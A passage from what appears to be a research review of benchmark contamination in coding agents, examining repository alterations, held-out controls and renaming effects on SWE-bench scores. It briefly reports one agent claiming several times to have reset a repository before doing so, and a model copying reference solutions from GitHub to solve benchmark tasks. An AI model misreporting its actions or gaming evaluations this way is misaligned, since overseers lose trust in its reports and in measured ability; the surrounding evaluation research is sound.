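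An agent can also undo the alteration, as MiniMax did in the qutebrowser run described earlier. In another run, Qwen noticed the alterations in Matplotlib, a plotting library, and decided to reset the repository, but it said several times that it had done so before it actually did. Other agents gave no sign of noticing. Opus repeatedly opened altered code in Requests, a library for web requests, without commenting on it.

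Finally, feedback from running the code can correct a mistaken memory. In the version of the invented date function where the error is in the line that splits the text, the remembered fix changes nothing. An agent that applies that fix and then runs the example from the issue still gets 3 May instead of 5 March. It can then read the function properly and correct the right line. Its final patch passes the tests, so it gets the same score as if it had read the code from the start.

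Drăgoi favours this explanation for the difference between agents and single-pass models. The logs support it only weakly. Both agents ran 13–15% more searches on the fully altered version, but neither increase was significant. A direct test would prevent the agents from running code on either the original or the altered copy. If feedback from running code normally corrects their mistaken memories, the drop in performance from the original to the altered copy should then be larger.

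## Moving information across files and setting new tasks

RepoMirage, which Li and colleagues released in May 2026, moves some information to other files, whereas renaming and rewriting leave it all in its original file. An agent therefore has to read several files where one used to be enough. Scores fall by 17 points on average, more than any model lost in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

Li and colleagues want to test what they call repository context reasoning, the ability to find the relevant information across several files and work out how it fits together, and they don't present this fall as a measure of memorisation. An agent may have or lack this ability whether or not it has memorised the project. Inferring memorisation from a falling score assumes that the altered copy is no harder than the original, but Li and colleagues make it harder on purpose.

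### How many files a task needs

Li and colleagues start from the observation that GPT-5 opened only one file in 53.8% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it solved, or about 175 of 325. A file counts as opened if the agent sees any of its contents, including lines that a search prints. They conclude that a good score on the benchmark is weak evidence that an agent can reason across files.

That seems right, but there are several possible reasons one file was enough. Only 70 of the 500 gold patches change more than one file, so many tasks may not need a second. The issue may also name the file or function, or the model may remember where the fix belongs, as in the file-naming test by Liang and colleagues.

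In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents succeed more often when they read more of the surrounding code. For each file an agent edited, they took the files linked to it by imports and measured what share the agent had recently read. In 122 runs on SWE-bench Verified, this share predicted success no better than chance. They suggest that models may already know these popular projects and so need to read less of them, and that imports may also be a poor guide to which files matter.

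### Spreading one file over several

The invented date project can show all three of RepoMirage's alterations. Here it is with two checks added to the function:

```
datetools/
    __init__.py
    parsing.py
```

```python
# datetools/parsing.py
from datetime import date

def parse_date(text):
    if len(text) != 10:
        raise ValueError(text)
    year, month, day = text.split("-")
    if int(year) < 1900:
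        raise ValueError(text)
    return date(int(year), int(day), int(month))
```

The altered project would look something like this:

```
proxy_a.py
proxy_b.py
proxy_c.py
proxy_d.py
datetools/
    __init__.py
    parsing/
        __init__.py        stand-in that loads amber_kite.py
    amber_kite.py          the real code
    cobalt_reed.py         near-copy that nothing uses
    umber_finch.py         near-copy that nothing uses
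    dependency_1.json      {"k7": 10, "q3": 1900}
```

```python
# datetools/amber_kite.py
import json
from pathlib import Path
from proxy_a import dep_1 as date

folder = Path(__file__).parent
values = json.loads((folder / "dependency_1.json").read_text())

def parse_date(text):
    if len(text) != values["k7"]:
        raise ValueError(text)
    year, month, day = text.split("-")
    if int(year) < values["q3"]:
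        raise ValueError(text)
    return date(int(year), int(day), int(month))
```

The function still gets `date` from Python's own `datetime` module, but through a chain of four files. `proxy_a.py` contains only the line `from proxy_b import dep_2 as dep_1`. The next two files each import from the following file in the same way, and `proxy_d.py` imports `date` from `datetime`. Li and colleagues reroute only imports that don't depend on the project's own layout, because rerouting the others could break the program.

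The file that needs fixing also has a new, meaningless name. The rest of the project can still import `datetools.parsing`, because a folder called `parsing` now contains a small stand-in module that loads the real code from `amber_kite.py`. The near-copies beside it contain small errors, such as a reversed condition. If an agent corrects the date bug in one of these copies, `cobalt_reed.py`, the tests still fail because that file never runs.

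Finally, the constants 10 and 1900 have moved to a JSON file, a plain text file of keys and values. Each JSON file holds up to three constants, so a source file with more than three would need more than one JSON file.

To check that a task is still solvable, Li and colleagues apply the gold patch to the original project, alter the result, and run the FAIL_TO_PASS tests. Chen and colleagues' acceptance rule does not include this step. Li and colleagues also run the PASS_TO_PASS tests on the altered copy without the fix.

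After these changes, a search for `parse_date` finds three definitions instead of one, and the agent has to work out which one runs. Once the agent has found the date bug, it is no harder to understand than before. The function has kept its name, and the remembered fix would still work in the right file. The alterations therefore make it harder to find where the fix belongs, much more than they interfere with memory of the fix.

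### Results on the original issues

Li and colleagues call this part of the benchmark RepoMirage-Perturb. They tested eight models in mini-SWE-agent with a limit of 250 steps. The average resolve rate fell by about a quarter, from 66.8% on the original repositories to 49.8% on the altered ones. This drop is well outside the range that Bjarnason and colleagues found between identical runs. The number of files opened per task rose from 4.8 to 13.2.

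Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost the smallest share of its original score, 16%, and GPT-4.1 lost the largest, 53%. The two models differ less in percentage points, because Claude started at 75.2% and lost about 12 points, while GPT-4.1 started at 38.4% and lost about 20.

An ICLR paper also named *RepoMirage* reports a larger drop for an older model. GPT-4o resolved 52 of 158 SWE-bench Verified tasks (32.91%) in their original form and 12 (7.59%) after alteration. The alterations covered the prompts as well as the repositories, so the two papers' results aren't directly comparable.

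### Four new types of task

In the second part of the benchmark, RepoMirage-Extend, most of the tasks are no longer about fixing the original issue. Li and colleagues start from the altered repositories, remove something from most of them, and ask the agent to restore it. Each of the 500 tasks becomes one of four types:

- **Import chain.** The researchers empty a file in the middle of a chain, such as `proxy_b.py`. The agent has to see what `proxy_a.py` asks for and what `proxy_c.py` provides, and write the missing link. A script then checks that the real code gets the right module again. The agent doesn't have to reproduce the original line.
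- **Real file.** The stand-in no longer identifies the file it should load. The agent has to choose between `amber_kite.py` and the near-copies, and a script checks which file the stand-in now loads.
- **Missing constants.** The JSON file still contains 10 and 1900 but has lost the keys `k7` and `q3`. The agent has to infer from the code that `k7` is a length and `q3` is a year. A script combines all the JSON files and compares the keys and values with the originals.
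- **Multi-file issue.** These are the 70 tasks whose gold patches change several files. The agent still has to fix the original issue in the altered repository, and the benchmark's usual tests decide whether it succeeded.

For the three restoration types, the prompt lists the files the agent may change, and the script rejects any solution that changes other files. Li and colleagues run each script before removing anything, to confirm that the complete version passes.

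The table gives the averages for the eight models. The column for the original issue covers the same tasks in their ordinary SWE-bench Verified form.

| Type | Tasks | Original issue | RepoMirage-Extend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import chain | 144 | 72.8% | 17.2% |
| Real file | 142 | 71.8% | 28.3% |
| Missing constants | 144 | 71.3% | 33.9% |
| Multi-file issue | 70 | 34.8% | 17.9% |
| All | 500 | 66.8% | 25.3% |

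Li and colleagues describe the result as a decline from 66.8% to 25.3% and take it as evidence of a serious weakness. Unlike the other experiments, however, this one mostly compares performance on different goals, because 430 of the 500 tasks have a new one. An agent might fail to match `q3` with 1900 and still be able to swap the day and the month. Only the multi-file issues keep both the goal and the tests, and they account for about 2.4 points of the 41.5-point difference in averages.

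Guessing hardly ever fixes a real bug, but an agent that picks one of three candidate files at random will be right a third of the time. Even with ten candidates it would be right 10% of the time, yet GPT-4.1 scored 3.5% on the real-file tasks and Qwen3-Coder-Next scored 7.0%. These models may have tended to choose the near-copies, or they may have failed for another reason, such as editing a file the prompt didn't allow them to change.

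The multi-file issues do allow a fair comparison, and the average resolve rate on them fell by about half. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 29 solved tasks to 11. If its overall loss of 16% on RepoMirage-Perturb includes these tasks, it lost about 60 tasks in total, including 62% of its multi-file solutions but only 12% of the others. We would expect this if it were weak at reasoning across files. However, GPT-5 lost only 4 of its 22 multi-file solutions, so the pattern doesn't hold for every model.

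Success on the original issues also poorly predicted success on the new tasks. MiniMax-M2.7 resolved the most original issues, 78.0%, but had the second-lowest score on RepoMirage-Extend, 14.8%. Li and colleagues infer that the new tasks measure a distinct ability. They may measure several abilities, because the models' results also vary a lot between task types. Gemini 3.1 Pro restored 71.5% of the missing constants but only 22.2% of the import chains.

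Researchers can generate new tasks like these by rule and grade them automatically. Nobody has published the answers, so an agent can't have task memory of them. Repository familiarity could still help, because an agent that remembers Django's source code might recognise the real file when the near-copies differ from what it remembers. A high score on the real-file tasks would therefore not prove that the agent had traced how the files fit together.

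### More exploring before each edit

Li and colleagues also examined what GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 did during their runs. They sorted each command into exploring, editing or testing, and calculated how often one kind of action followed another:

*p*(*a* → *b*) = (number of times *b* follows *a*) / (number of times any action follows *a*)

In the altered repositories, both agents opened more files and spent a larger share of their steps exploring before the first edit. After an exploring step, they were more likely to explore again and less likely to make an edit. Li and colleagues call this exploration drift and conclude that the agents had trouble using what they read to decide what to change.

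An agent without this trouble could produce the same figures. Suppose an agent needs four exploring steps to find a bug and then edits the right line. Three of the four steps lead to more exploring and one leads to an edit, so *p*(explore → edit) is 25%. If the information is spread out and the agent needs 12 steps, the probability falls to about 8%, even though the agent still edits as soon as it knows enough. Comparing successful and failed runs on the altered copies would be more informative.

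GPT-5's behaviour after testing is more suggestive. It went back from testing to exploring more often on the multi-file issues and the missing constants than on the original tasks. Li and colleagues think it did so because failed tests revealed that it had missed a related file or misunderstood how a constant was used.

### What the hints gave away

To find out why agents failed, Li and colleagues added a hint to the prompt. They explained that the repository contained renamed files with near-copies beside them, that files starting with `proxy_` formed a four-layer import chain, that files starting with `dependency_` held constants, and that a folder with the original file's name loaded the real code. The hint was the same for every task and didn't give the answer or identify the file to edit.

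The effect on GPT-5 was largest for import chains, where its success rate rose from 11.1% to 81.9%, or from 16 tasks to 118. Its rate rose from 35.9% to 60.6% on the real-file tasks and from 36.8% to 61.8% on the missing constants. DeepSeek-V3.2 improved from 59.9% to 84.5% on the real-file tasks and from 57.6% to 85.4% on the missing constants.

Li and colleagues believe that agents see the files they need but fail to organise them into a usable picture of the repository, and that the hint supplies this picture. Results on unaltered repositories give this view some support. In *ContextBench* (2026), experts marked the code needed to resolve each of 1,136 issues, and agents had to list the code they considered essential before submitting a patch. Agents often opened relevant code but left it off the list. The benchmark's measure of this loss ranged from 0.179 for GPT-5 to 0.435 for Devstral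 2.

But the hint may have helped simply by explaining an artificial puzzle. An agent that finds an empty `proxy_b.py` has no particular reason to expect a chain of four files that only pass an import along, since programmers don't normally write such chains. Once it knows the rule, it can fill the gap with one line. This would explain why GPT-5 improved most on the import chains, where the hint comes closest to explaining how to solve the task.

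A large improvement after agents receive new facts doesn't show that they were bad at organising the facts they already had. Mohammadi and colleagues asked models to update code for invented libraries. Without the libraries' rules, none of 154 attempts met any of the 12 requirements. With the rules and source files in the prompt, 299 of 300 attempts met at least nine. The models had lacked information and used it well once they had it. In RepoMirage, however, an agent could discover the rules by reading the repository, so not discovering them is still a failure of some kind, though it may not matter in ordinary code.

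If agents generally struggled to organise what they read, a description of the repository's structure should also help a lot when nobody has altered the code. The gains there are much smaller:

- Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, gave agents files of guidance that a model had written about each repository, usually including an overview. The average resolve rate fell by 0.5% on 300 SWE-bench tasks and by 2% on 138 tasks from lesser-known projects. Neither change was significant, but costs rose by 20% and 23%.
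- Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?*, added comments to the code that listed, for example, which functions call each other. Agents found the right functions 2.2 percentage points more often, and success in a single run rose by 3.4 points on medium-sized repositories.
- GitHub Next's *Repo Mind* gives agents context drawn from the whole codebase. It raised the company's measure of how consistently an agent solves a problem over three attempts by 6.7 points.

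The hint raised GPT-5's score on the restoration tasks by between 25 and 71 points. Most of that gain therefore probably came from understanding the alterations, although agents may also have a smaller problem organising information in ordinary repositories.

### Exploring first with RepoAnchor

Li and colleagues then tried to get agents to work out the structure for themselves. Their method, RepoAnchor, splits the work between two agents. The first explores the repository without editing any source code and writes a summary of the relevant files, how they depend on each other, what it confirmed by running code, and what remains unclear. The second reads the summary and does the task.

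In one Django task, for example, resolving the issue requires changing how forms read their values. The alteration renamed `forms.py` to `flux_cinder_hh.py` and `boundfield.py` to `matrix_echo_glyph_mk46.py`. The first agent recorded which stand-in loaded which file. It also noted that a method called `get_bound_field()` returns a `BoundField` object. This connection matters for the issue and would be just as useful in the original repository.

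RepoAnchor improved the results of all four tested models on all four types of task. On the multi-file issues, its summary of the particular files helped more than the hint, which described the alterations in general terms. This is the best evidence for Li and colleagues' explanation, because these tasks involve fixing real issues.

However, RepoAnchor does more than split the work. The first agent's prompt includes a warning not to trust file names or other surface patterns and an instruction to confirm its conclusions by running code. This is good advice in a repository full of near-copies, and it might have helped a single agent too. RepoAnchor also gives the model a second run to check and correct the results of the first. Testing a single agent with the same warning and the same total number of steps would show how much the written summary contributes.

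### How much real code looks like this

Each alteration resembles something programmers do. Many Python packages have an `__init__.py` file that passes on code from elsewhere, and projects sometimes keep old copies of files that nobody has used for a long time. Settings are often stored outside the code. Lin and colleagues give the example of a timeout in a configuration file that affects a database connection, a load balancer and a mechanism for handling failures, each in a different module. The ICLR paper likewise defends its alterations on the grounds that real repositories have messy layouts and misleading names.

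Real projects rarely contain obstacles as extreme as RepoMirage's, though. A programmer who moved the number 10 into a settings file would probably call it `date_length` rather than `k7`, so that others could search for it and guess its purpose. An old copy of a file usually differs from the current one because the project has since changed, rather than because someone planted an error in it. In the altered repositories, all of these obstacles also occur together, around the file that needs fixing.

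Needing to read several files is more realistic. The pull requests Gloaguen and colleagues collected from lesser-known projects change 2.5 files on average. In *ContextBench*, the code that experts considered necessary covers about four files per task, although the benchmark favours tasks with widely spread edits. Researchers can therefore study reasoning across files without altering the repositories. On the original repositories, Li and colleagues' eight models resolved 34.8% of the 70 multi-file issues and 72.0% of the other 430. Multi-file issues may also be harder because the changes are larger or the hidden tests stricter, so a fair comparison would match the two groups on the size of the gold patch.

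## Whether the altered task is simply harder

RepoMirage makes its tasks harder on purpose, but renaming or rewriting code isn't supposed to make a task harder. If a programmer who had never seen either version of the code would also do worse on the altered one, part of the drop in an agent's score comes from added difficulty rather than memorisation.

Altering a repository can slow an agent by making the task harder for any solver or by removing a shortcut that only some solvers had. If the code that needs fixing now sits behind three extra files, any solver has to open them, and an agent with a step limit may run out of steps. Renaming Django's `validators.py` slows an agent that used to go straight to the file, but a newcomer would have had to search for it anyway. Only the loss of a shortcut is evidence of memory, but both problems look like extra searching in the record of a run.

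Even a mild change to a task can greatly lower the scores of models that have not memorised the answers. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) describes a reanalysis by Xiao and Cheng of results on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense. Models that had not trained on the test scored about 21 points lower on paraphrased questions than on the originals. Without those models for comparison, a drop of that size would look like strong evidence of memorisation.

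### Subtracting the drop on held-out tasks

The ideal comparison would use a copy of the agent with the same skills and no memory of the tasks. Nobody has such a copy, but researchers can instead use tasks that the agent can't remember. They make the same alteration to held-out tasks and measure the drop there. This estimates what the alteration costs an agent without task memory, and they subtract it from the drop on the old tasks:

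effect of memory = (original − altered on old tasks) − (original − altered on held-out tasks)

Suppose an agent falls from 50% to 38% on old tasks and from 40% to 35% on held-out tasks. The alteration alone seems to account for 5 of the 12 points lost on old tasks, and memory for the other 7.

Statisticians call this design difference in differences. The two sets of tasks don't have to be equally hard, because the researchers compare each set only with itself. But if the agent remembered nothing, the alteration would have to lower its score by the same amount on both sets, and nobody can check this directly.

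Chen and colleagues ran this control with GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks, all newer than the model. The tasks come from the March 2026 edition of the regularly updated collection that Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues introduced in *SWE-rebench* (2025). The table compares the results with all four of SchrodingerRepo's changes in place.

| | SWE-bench Verified | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Resolve rate, original | 46.8% | 17.27% |
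| Resolve rate, altered | 35.6% | 17.27% |
| Actions per task, original | 11.3 | 15.8 |
| Actions per task, altered | 19.8 | 17.1 |
| Increase in input tokens | 255% | 22% |

The model resolved 19 of the 110 held-out tasks both times. The subtraction gives 11.2 − 0 = 11.2 points, so memory would account for the whole drop. Chen and colleagues conclude that their alterations don't make the tasks harder.

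### What 110 tasks can rule out

That conclusion is too strong for such a small experiment. On Verified, the model lost 24% of its original score. If the alterations made tasks harder for everyone and cost the same share on the held-out set, the model would have lost about 4 points there, or 4 to 5 tasks. If each held-out score comes from a single run, its standard error is:

√(0.1727 × 0.8273 / 110) ≈ 0.036, or 3.6 points

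The standard error of the difference between two independent scores would be 5.1 points. Using the same tasks twice removes the error from the choice of tasks, but not the run-to-run noise. At the median level that Bjarnason and colleagues found on Verified, this noise would be about 3.2 points per run on 110 tasks and 4.5 points for the difference between two runs, so a loss of 4 points could easily have gone unnoticed.

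A drop of 11 points, from 19 tasks to 7, would probably have been visible in the control. The control is therefore reasonable evidence that the alterations don't lower all scores by the same number of points, but very weak evidence that they don't lower them by the same proportion.

The 17.27% figure corresponds to a whole number of tasks, so it may come from a single run, like the scores on Verified. Averaging several runs would reduce the noise.

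The low score also makes the control less informative, because an alteration can only lower the score on tasks that the agent would otherwise solve, and there were just 19 of these. They were probably among the easiest, perhaps because the issue named the faulty function, so a longer search may have made little difference. GPT-5.4-mini apparently ran with reasoning turned off. With reasoning on, it might solve more of the held-out tasks, which would make the control more informative.

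Opoku and Banahene's simulations suggest roughly how many items a reliable control needs. They gave the public wording of maths questions a 10-point advantage and applied a strict rule that also allowed for differences between the public and control questions. With 200 public questions and 60 private controls, the rule detected the advantage in 5% of simulated audits. With 800 and 200, the figure was 58%. Code repair is a different task and the rule is strict, but a control with 110 tasks and one model is clearly small.

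The number of actions is better evidence than the resolve rate, because every run contributes to it whether or not the agent succeeds. The alterations added 8.6 actions per task on Verified but only 1.3 on the held-out tasks. If strange names slowed down every reader, the held-out runs should have become much longer too.

But the alterations may have changed less in the held-out repositories. Chen and colleagues observe that costs rose more in widely used, long-standing repositories, which they take as a sign of familiarity. These repositories are probably also larger, with more names to change and more places to search. Comparing repositories of similar size would help separate the two explanations.

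The control also provides little evidence about the other three models. GPT-5.4-mini's runs were on average far below the action limit, but some of DeepSeek's may have reached it even if the model remembered nothing.

### Which kind of memory the control isolates

A held-out task has a new fix, but the project may be old and well known. If the agent is familiar with the project's repository, renaming takes away that familiarity on held-out tasks too. The subtraction then removes the effect of lost familiarity along with the effect of added difficulty.

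| Source of the held-out tasks | What the drop on them includes | What the subtraction leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The same projects as the old tasks | Added difficulty and lost familiarity | Task memory |
| Projects the model doesn't know | Added difficulty | Task memory and repository familiarity |

SWE-rebench lies between these cases. Its first edition had 294 tasks from 169 public repositories. Models have probably seen many of these repositories, but few can be as familiar as Django. The 11.2 points may therefore reflect both task memory and an unknown amount of familiarity. Altering new issues from Django and from obscure projects in the same way would help separate the two.

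*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) could supply tasks of the second type. Experts wrote its 100 tasks for unfamiliar codebases, and 76 of them are private. The benchmark's developers also checked the tasks for similarity to 93 public benchmark datasets.

New issues from the same projects have a different drawback. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that training on reworded test items also improved performance on other items from the same benchmark. An agent that memorised many old Django fixes might similarly do better on new Django issues. If renaming removed that benefit, the subtraction would include the loss in the added difficulty and so understate the effect of memory.

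Comparing famous and less famous projects within Verified can't rule out memorisation. *The Recall Trap* (2026) examined whether memorisation could explain an effect of how researchers choose the code they show a model. The size of the effect was almost unrelated to a project's number of GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity (correlation about 0.12). But every project in Verified is popular, so memory could still affect all of them. The study calls a benchmark from after the training cutoff "the decisive control".

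Another option is to keep the tasks fixed and compare models trained before and after the tasks appeared. But newer models are usually better, so the two groups are hard to compare. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) found a stable effect only when the groups overlapped in ability.

### Why scores on different benchmarks are hard to compare

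A simpler method is to compare a model's scores on an old benchmark and a newer one, without altering any tasks. GPT-5.4-mini scored almost 30 points higher on Verified than on the held-out tasks. But it still resolved 35.6% of the altered Verified tasks, twice its rate on the held-out set. Unless memory still helps the model a lot on the altered tasks, most of the gap must come from other differences between the benchmarks.

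One such difference is quality control. People screened the tasks in Verified, while Badertdinov and colleagues trained a model to imitate those reviewers for SWE-rebench. On validation examples, the model agreed with the reviewers 67% of the time on whether the tests were fair and 79% on whether the issue was clear. Always giving the more common answer about clarity would have done just as well. If more of the SWE-rebench tasks are unclear or have unfair tests, scores will be lower for reasons unrelated to memory.

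SWE-bench Pro shows how common faulty tasks can be. OpenAI recommended it in February 2026 as a replacement for Verified. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later reported an audit of the 731 public tasks. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) dates the audit to July. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by researchers judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and software engineers, five for each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

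These faults can raise or lower scores, because some tests accept incomplete patches and others reject correct ones. Subtracting 30 points therefore wouldn't correct a comparison between Pro and Verified. As Ganhotra points out, OpenAI also didn't publish its verdicts on individual tasks, so others couldn't use them to exclude the faulty tasks and recalculate scores.

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) later repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on the 642 that remain. They also found that one leading model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those 351.

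An agent with internet access can look up a fix that it doesn't remember, and the new names in an altered repository may make that fix harder to find. Part of the drop in score would then reflect lost access to the answer. Held-out tasks don't prevent this, because their fixes are also online by the time of the test. Researchers have to block network access for every version.

Faulty tasks distort results less when researchers compare two versions of the same task than when they compare two benchmarks. A model fails an impossible task in both versions, so that task adds nothing to the drop in score. If 30% of the tasks are impossible, a true drop of 10 points on the others appears as 7. Faulty tasks therefore make the measured drop too small, but they can't create a drop by themselves. They can create a large gap between two benchmarks even if the model remembers nothing.

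### Correcting for difficulty with other models

Other models can also provide a baseline. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) ran a set of reference models on an original benchmark and a related one, such as a version with rephrased questions. It then fitted a curve that predicts a model's score on the original from its score on the related benchmark. If the related benchmark is harder for every model, the curve accounts for this.

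In one illustration, a model scores 60% on the related benchmark. The curve predicts 37% on the original, but the model scores 72%, which is 35 points higher than expected.

Dekoninck and colleagues tested the method on 61 models that they had deliberately trained on test questions or rephrased versions of them. It detected 89% of the models trained on the exact questions when the related benchmark consisted of rephrased questions, and 98% of all 61 models when it consisted of newly written questions of the same kind. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the estimated effect was on average 2.28 times as large with new questions as with rephrased ones, evidently because the models had learned something that still helped when the wording changed.

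ConStat would be hard to apply to altered repositories, because nearly all current coding models have probably trained on projects like Django. If the reference models are contaminated too, ConStat measures only how much a model differs from them. For the models that Chen and colleagues tested, it might show that one relies on memory more than another, but not how much any of them relies on it.

### Training models on leaked answers

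Researchers can avoid the uncertainty about training data by deliberately training a model on a benchmark's answers. In *Is Your Benchmark Still Useful?*, Guan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model for 20 passes over CRUXEval, a benchmark in which models predict the output of short Python functions. The model's score on the original functions roughly tripled.

The researchers then changed `for` loops to `while` loops, replaced numbers with calculations (5 became 7 − 2) and gave the variables random names. With all three changes, the extra training made almost no difference to the score. This suggests that altering code can remove nearly all the benefit of memorised answers.

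The same three changes lowered the score of DeepSeek V3, which Guan and colleagues had not trained on the benchmark, from 65.8% to 45.9%. Some of this drop could come from solutions memorised in its original training, but calculating 7 − 2 is also extra work for any solver. The tested functions may also differ in difficulty. Guan and colleagues count only the functions that a change can affect, such as 455 of 800 for the number change, but appear to compare every result with the same original score.

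Much more of the benefit survived in experiments that reworded questions. Opoku and Banahene trained four small models on 100 GSM8K questions and used another 100 as controls. After subtracting the change on the controls, they found that training on the leaked questions had raised accuracy by 25 points on the exact wording and by 19 points on unseen paraphrases. A comparison of original and paraphrased questions would detect only the 6-point difference, about a quarter of the effect. The share it would miss is uncertain and could be anywhere from half to all of the effect. For one model, StableLM, the leak raised accuracy by 18 points, but the comparison slightly favoured the paraphrases.

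*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) found a similar pattern with programming tasks in Python and SQL. Each task depended on which of four values belonged to a particular key, an arbitrary fact that a model couldn't work out. Singh trained two copies of each model, each on the facts for a different half of the tasks. Every task therefore had one copy that had seen the answer and one that hadn't, so differences in difficulty between tasks couldn't distort the comparison.

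Models that had seen the answer gained 3.2 to 10.7 points in accuracy, averaging 6.3. The average gain was still 6.3 points after Singh paraphrased the tasks, and 4.1 after changes to the database structure or the programming interface. But the models still received the key they had learned to associate with the answer. Renaming a repository can remove the names that would serve as such a key.

According to Opoku and Banahene, *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) tested 20 ways of updating benchmarks to protect them from contamination. None that preserved the meaning made the benchmarks significantly more resistant across all the tests. A held-out control corrects for added difficulty, but it can't detect memory that still helps after the alteration. If repositories behave like these benchmarks, the 11.2-point difference could understate the effect of memory even if the control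 is otherwise perfect.

Nobody appears to have published a deliberate-leak experiment with whole altered repositories. Researchers could adapt Singh's design by training two copies of an open model on different halves of a set of fixes, then running both copies on the original and altered repositories. The copy that hadn't trained on a task's fix would show how much harder the alteration makes that task. If the other copy did better on the altered repository, the difference would show how much the memorised fix still helps. Both copies would still have some familiarity with the code from their original training, so little-known projects would work best.

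### Which repository studies had a control

Only Chen and colleagues repeated their alterations on held-out tasks.

| Study | Control for added difficulty |
|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 110 held-out tasks, with one of the four models |
| Mahmud and colleagues | No held-out tasks, but results on two benchmarks |
| Drăgoi | None |
| *RepoMirage* | None, and the added demands are intentional |
| Garg and colleagues | A private benchmark, with changes to the issue text only |

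The results from Mahmud and colleagues allow a rough version of the subtraction. OpenAI's recall tests found fewer and milder signs of memorisation on SWE-bench Pro than on Verified, so if memory caused the drops, they should be larger on Verified. The drops on Verified were in fact smaller, by 0.5 points with mini-SWE-agent and 1.8 points with OpenCode. These differences do not support memory as the main cause, but they are too small to show that it played no part, and the two benchmarks differ in other ways.

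Researchers also tried this kind of comparison on code models before coding agents became common. *Concerned with Data Contamination?* (2024) applied renaming and other changes to code from before and after the models' release. Replacing names with synonyms lowered the models' scores, and the study attributed this to the new names giving different hints about what the code does.

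## Names and conventions as information a reasoner may use

A strong engineer who has never seen Django can still use its names to find code. If a user reports that password resets fail, she can search the original repository for `password` and `reset`, and will probably find the right file within minutes. In a renamed copy, where those words have become `lantern` and `fold`, the same searches may find little, and she has to trace the reset page through the code instead. If she solves fewer tasks in the renamed copy, the gap can't be due to memory, because she had never seen Django.

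A name like `reset_password` is evidence of what a function does, and a newcomer may use it just as they may use the code. Inferring memorisation from a lower score on an altered repository overlooks this, because it assumes that the alteration removed nothing a reasoner could properly use.

The size of the gap would depend on the task. The Django username issue mentions `UsernameValidator`, and consistent renaming changes that name in both the issue and the code, so one search finds the class in either copy. Renaming hinders the engineer more when an issue describes only what a user saw.

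No study of altered repositories has tried this with real engineers. Chen and colleagues' reviewers confirmed that both versions of a task gave equivalent information, but they could compare the versions to see what each new name stood for, which a newcomer who sees only `LedgerSuite` can't do. The nearest substitute is the control on held-out tasks, which was too small to rule out a moderate loss.

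### Four kinds of renaming

How much evidence a renaming removes depends on the new names. The invented date function has its bug in the last line, which passes the day and the month in the wrong order. Here is that line under four kinds of renaming:

| Names | Last line of the function | What the names tell a newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | `date(int(year), int(day), int(month))` | What each value is |
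| Neutral placeholders | `date(int(var1), int(var3), int(var2))` | Nothing about meaning |
| Visually confusable strings | `date(int(lI1), int(l1I), int(lIl))` | Nothing, and they are hard to tell apart |
| Terms from another field | `date(int(femur), int(ulna), int(tibia))` | Something irrelevant |
| Misleading names | `date(int(year), int(month), int(day))` | Something false |

Neutral placeholders only remove information, and the reader can see that it is missing. (Here the numbers happen to reveal the swap, since 3 comes before 2.) Confusable strings also force the reader to keep checking which variable is which. Terms from another field carry a meaning that the reader must learn to ignore.

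The misleading version swaps the names of the month and day variables. The program runs exactly as before, but the last line now looks correct, and a reader who trusts the names will look for the bug in the line above, `year, day, month = text.split("-")`. A memorised instruction to put the month before the day would change nothing.

Chen and colleagues' change from *Query* to *Ledger* belongs mainly with the terms from another field, since ledgers come from accounting. It is also slightly misleading, because a newcomer might expect a `LedgerSuite` to store records, whereas Django's `QuerySet` describes a request to a database. The tool replaces names word by word, though, so related names still look related. Some of its other names are close to synonyms, such as `storage_engine/object_models` for `db/models`. The six to seven points that agents lost from renaming therefore combine the effects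 of several kinds of renaming, and we can't tell from the total which kinds caused the loss.

### Summarising code without its names

In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) measured how much models depend on names when they explain code. They had four models summarise programs before and after the names were changed. GPT-4o scored each summary against a reference, and they converted the scores to a 0–100 scale.

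The programs came from ClassEval and LiveCodeBench. ClassEval contains Python classes of the sort a company might write, and its variable names have a median length of about eight characters. LiveCodeBench contains solutions to programming contests, which mostly use names of one or two characters, such as `n` and `s`.

| Model | Classes, original | Classes, renamed | Contest code, original | Contest code, renamed |
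|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3 | 58.7 | 73.4 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 87.2 | 72.1 | 87.7 | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 87.7 | 76.7 | 83.6 | 78.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.2 | 66.4 | 77.5 | 78.2 |

The models lost 11 to 29 points on the classes and at most 6 on the contest code. One of the classes implements Minesweeper. GPT-4o identified the game and described how a player wins when the code had its original names. With the new names, it described updates to a grid line by line and never identified the game.

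That description may well have been accurate. It scored badly because the reference summary is about a game, and the clearest sign of the game was in names like `MinesweeperGame` and `sweep`. Without those names, many programmers would have missed it too. The results on contest code support this reading, because its names carried little information to begin with and removing them lowered scores only slightly. We would expect the loss of evidence to cause these drops whether or not the models had seen the programs in training.

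### Predicting what renamed code returns

Names should matter less when a model has to work out what a program returns for a given input, because they don't affect the result and a careful reader could ignore them. Le, Pham and colleagues tested this on 37 of the more complex classes and 96 of the more complex contest solutions, with five attempts at each. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the same four models lost on average under each kind of renaming.

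| Kind of renaming | Classes | Contest code |
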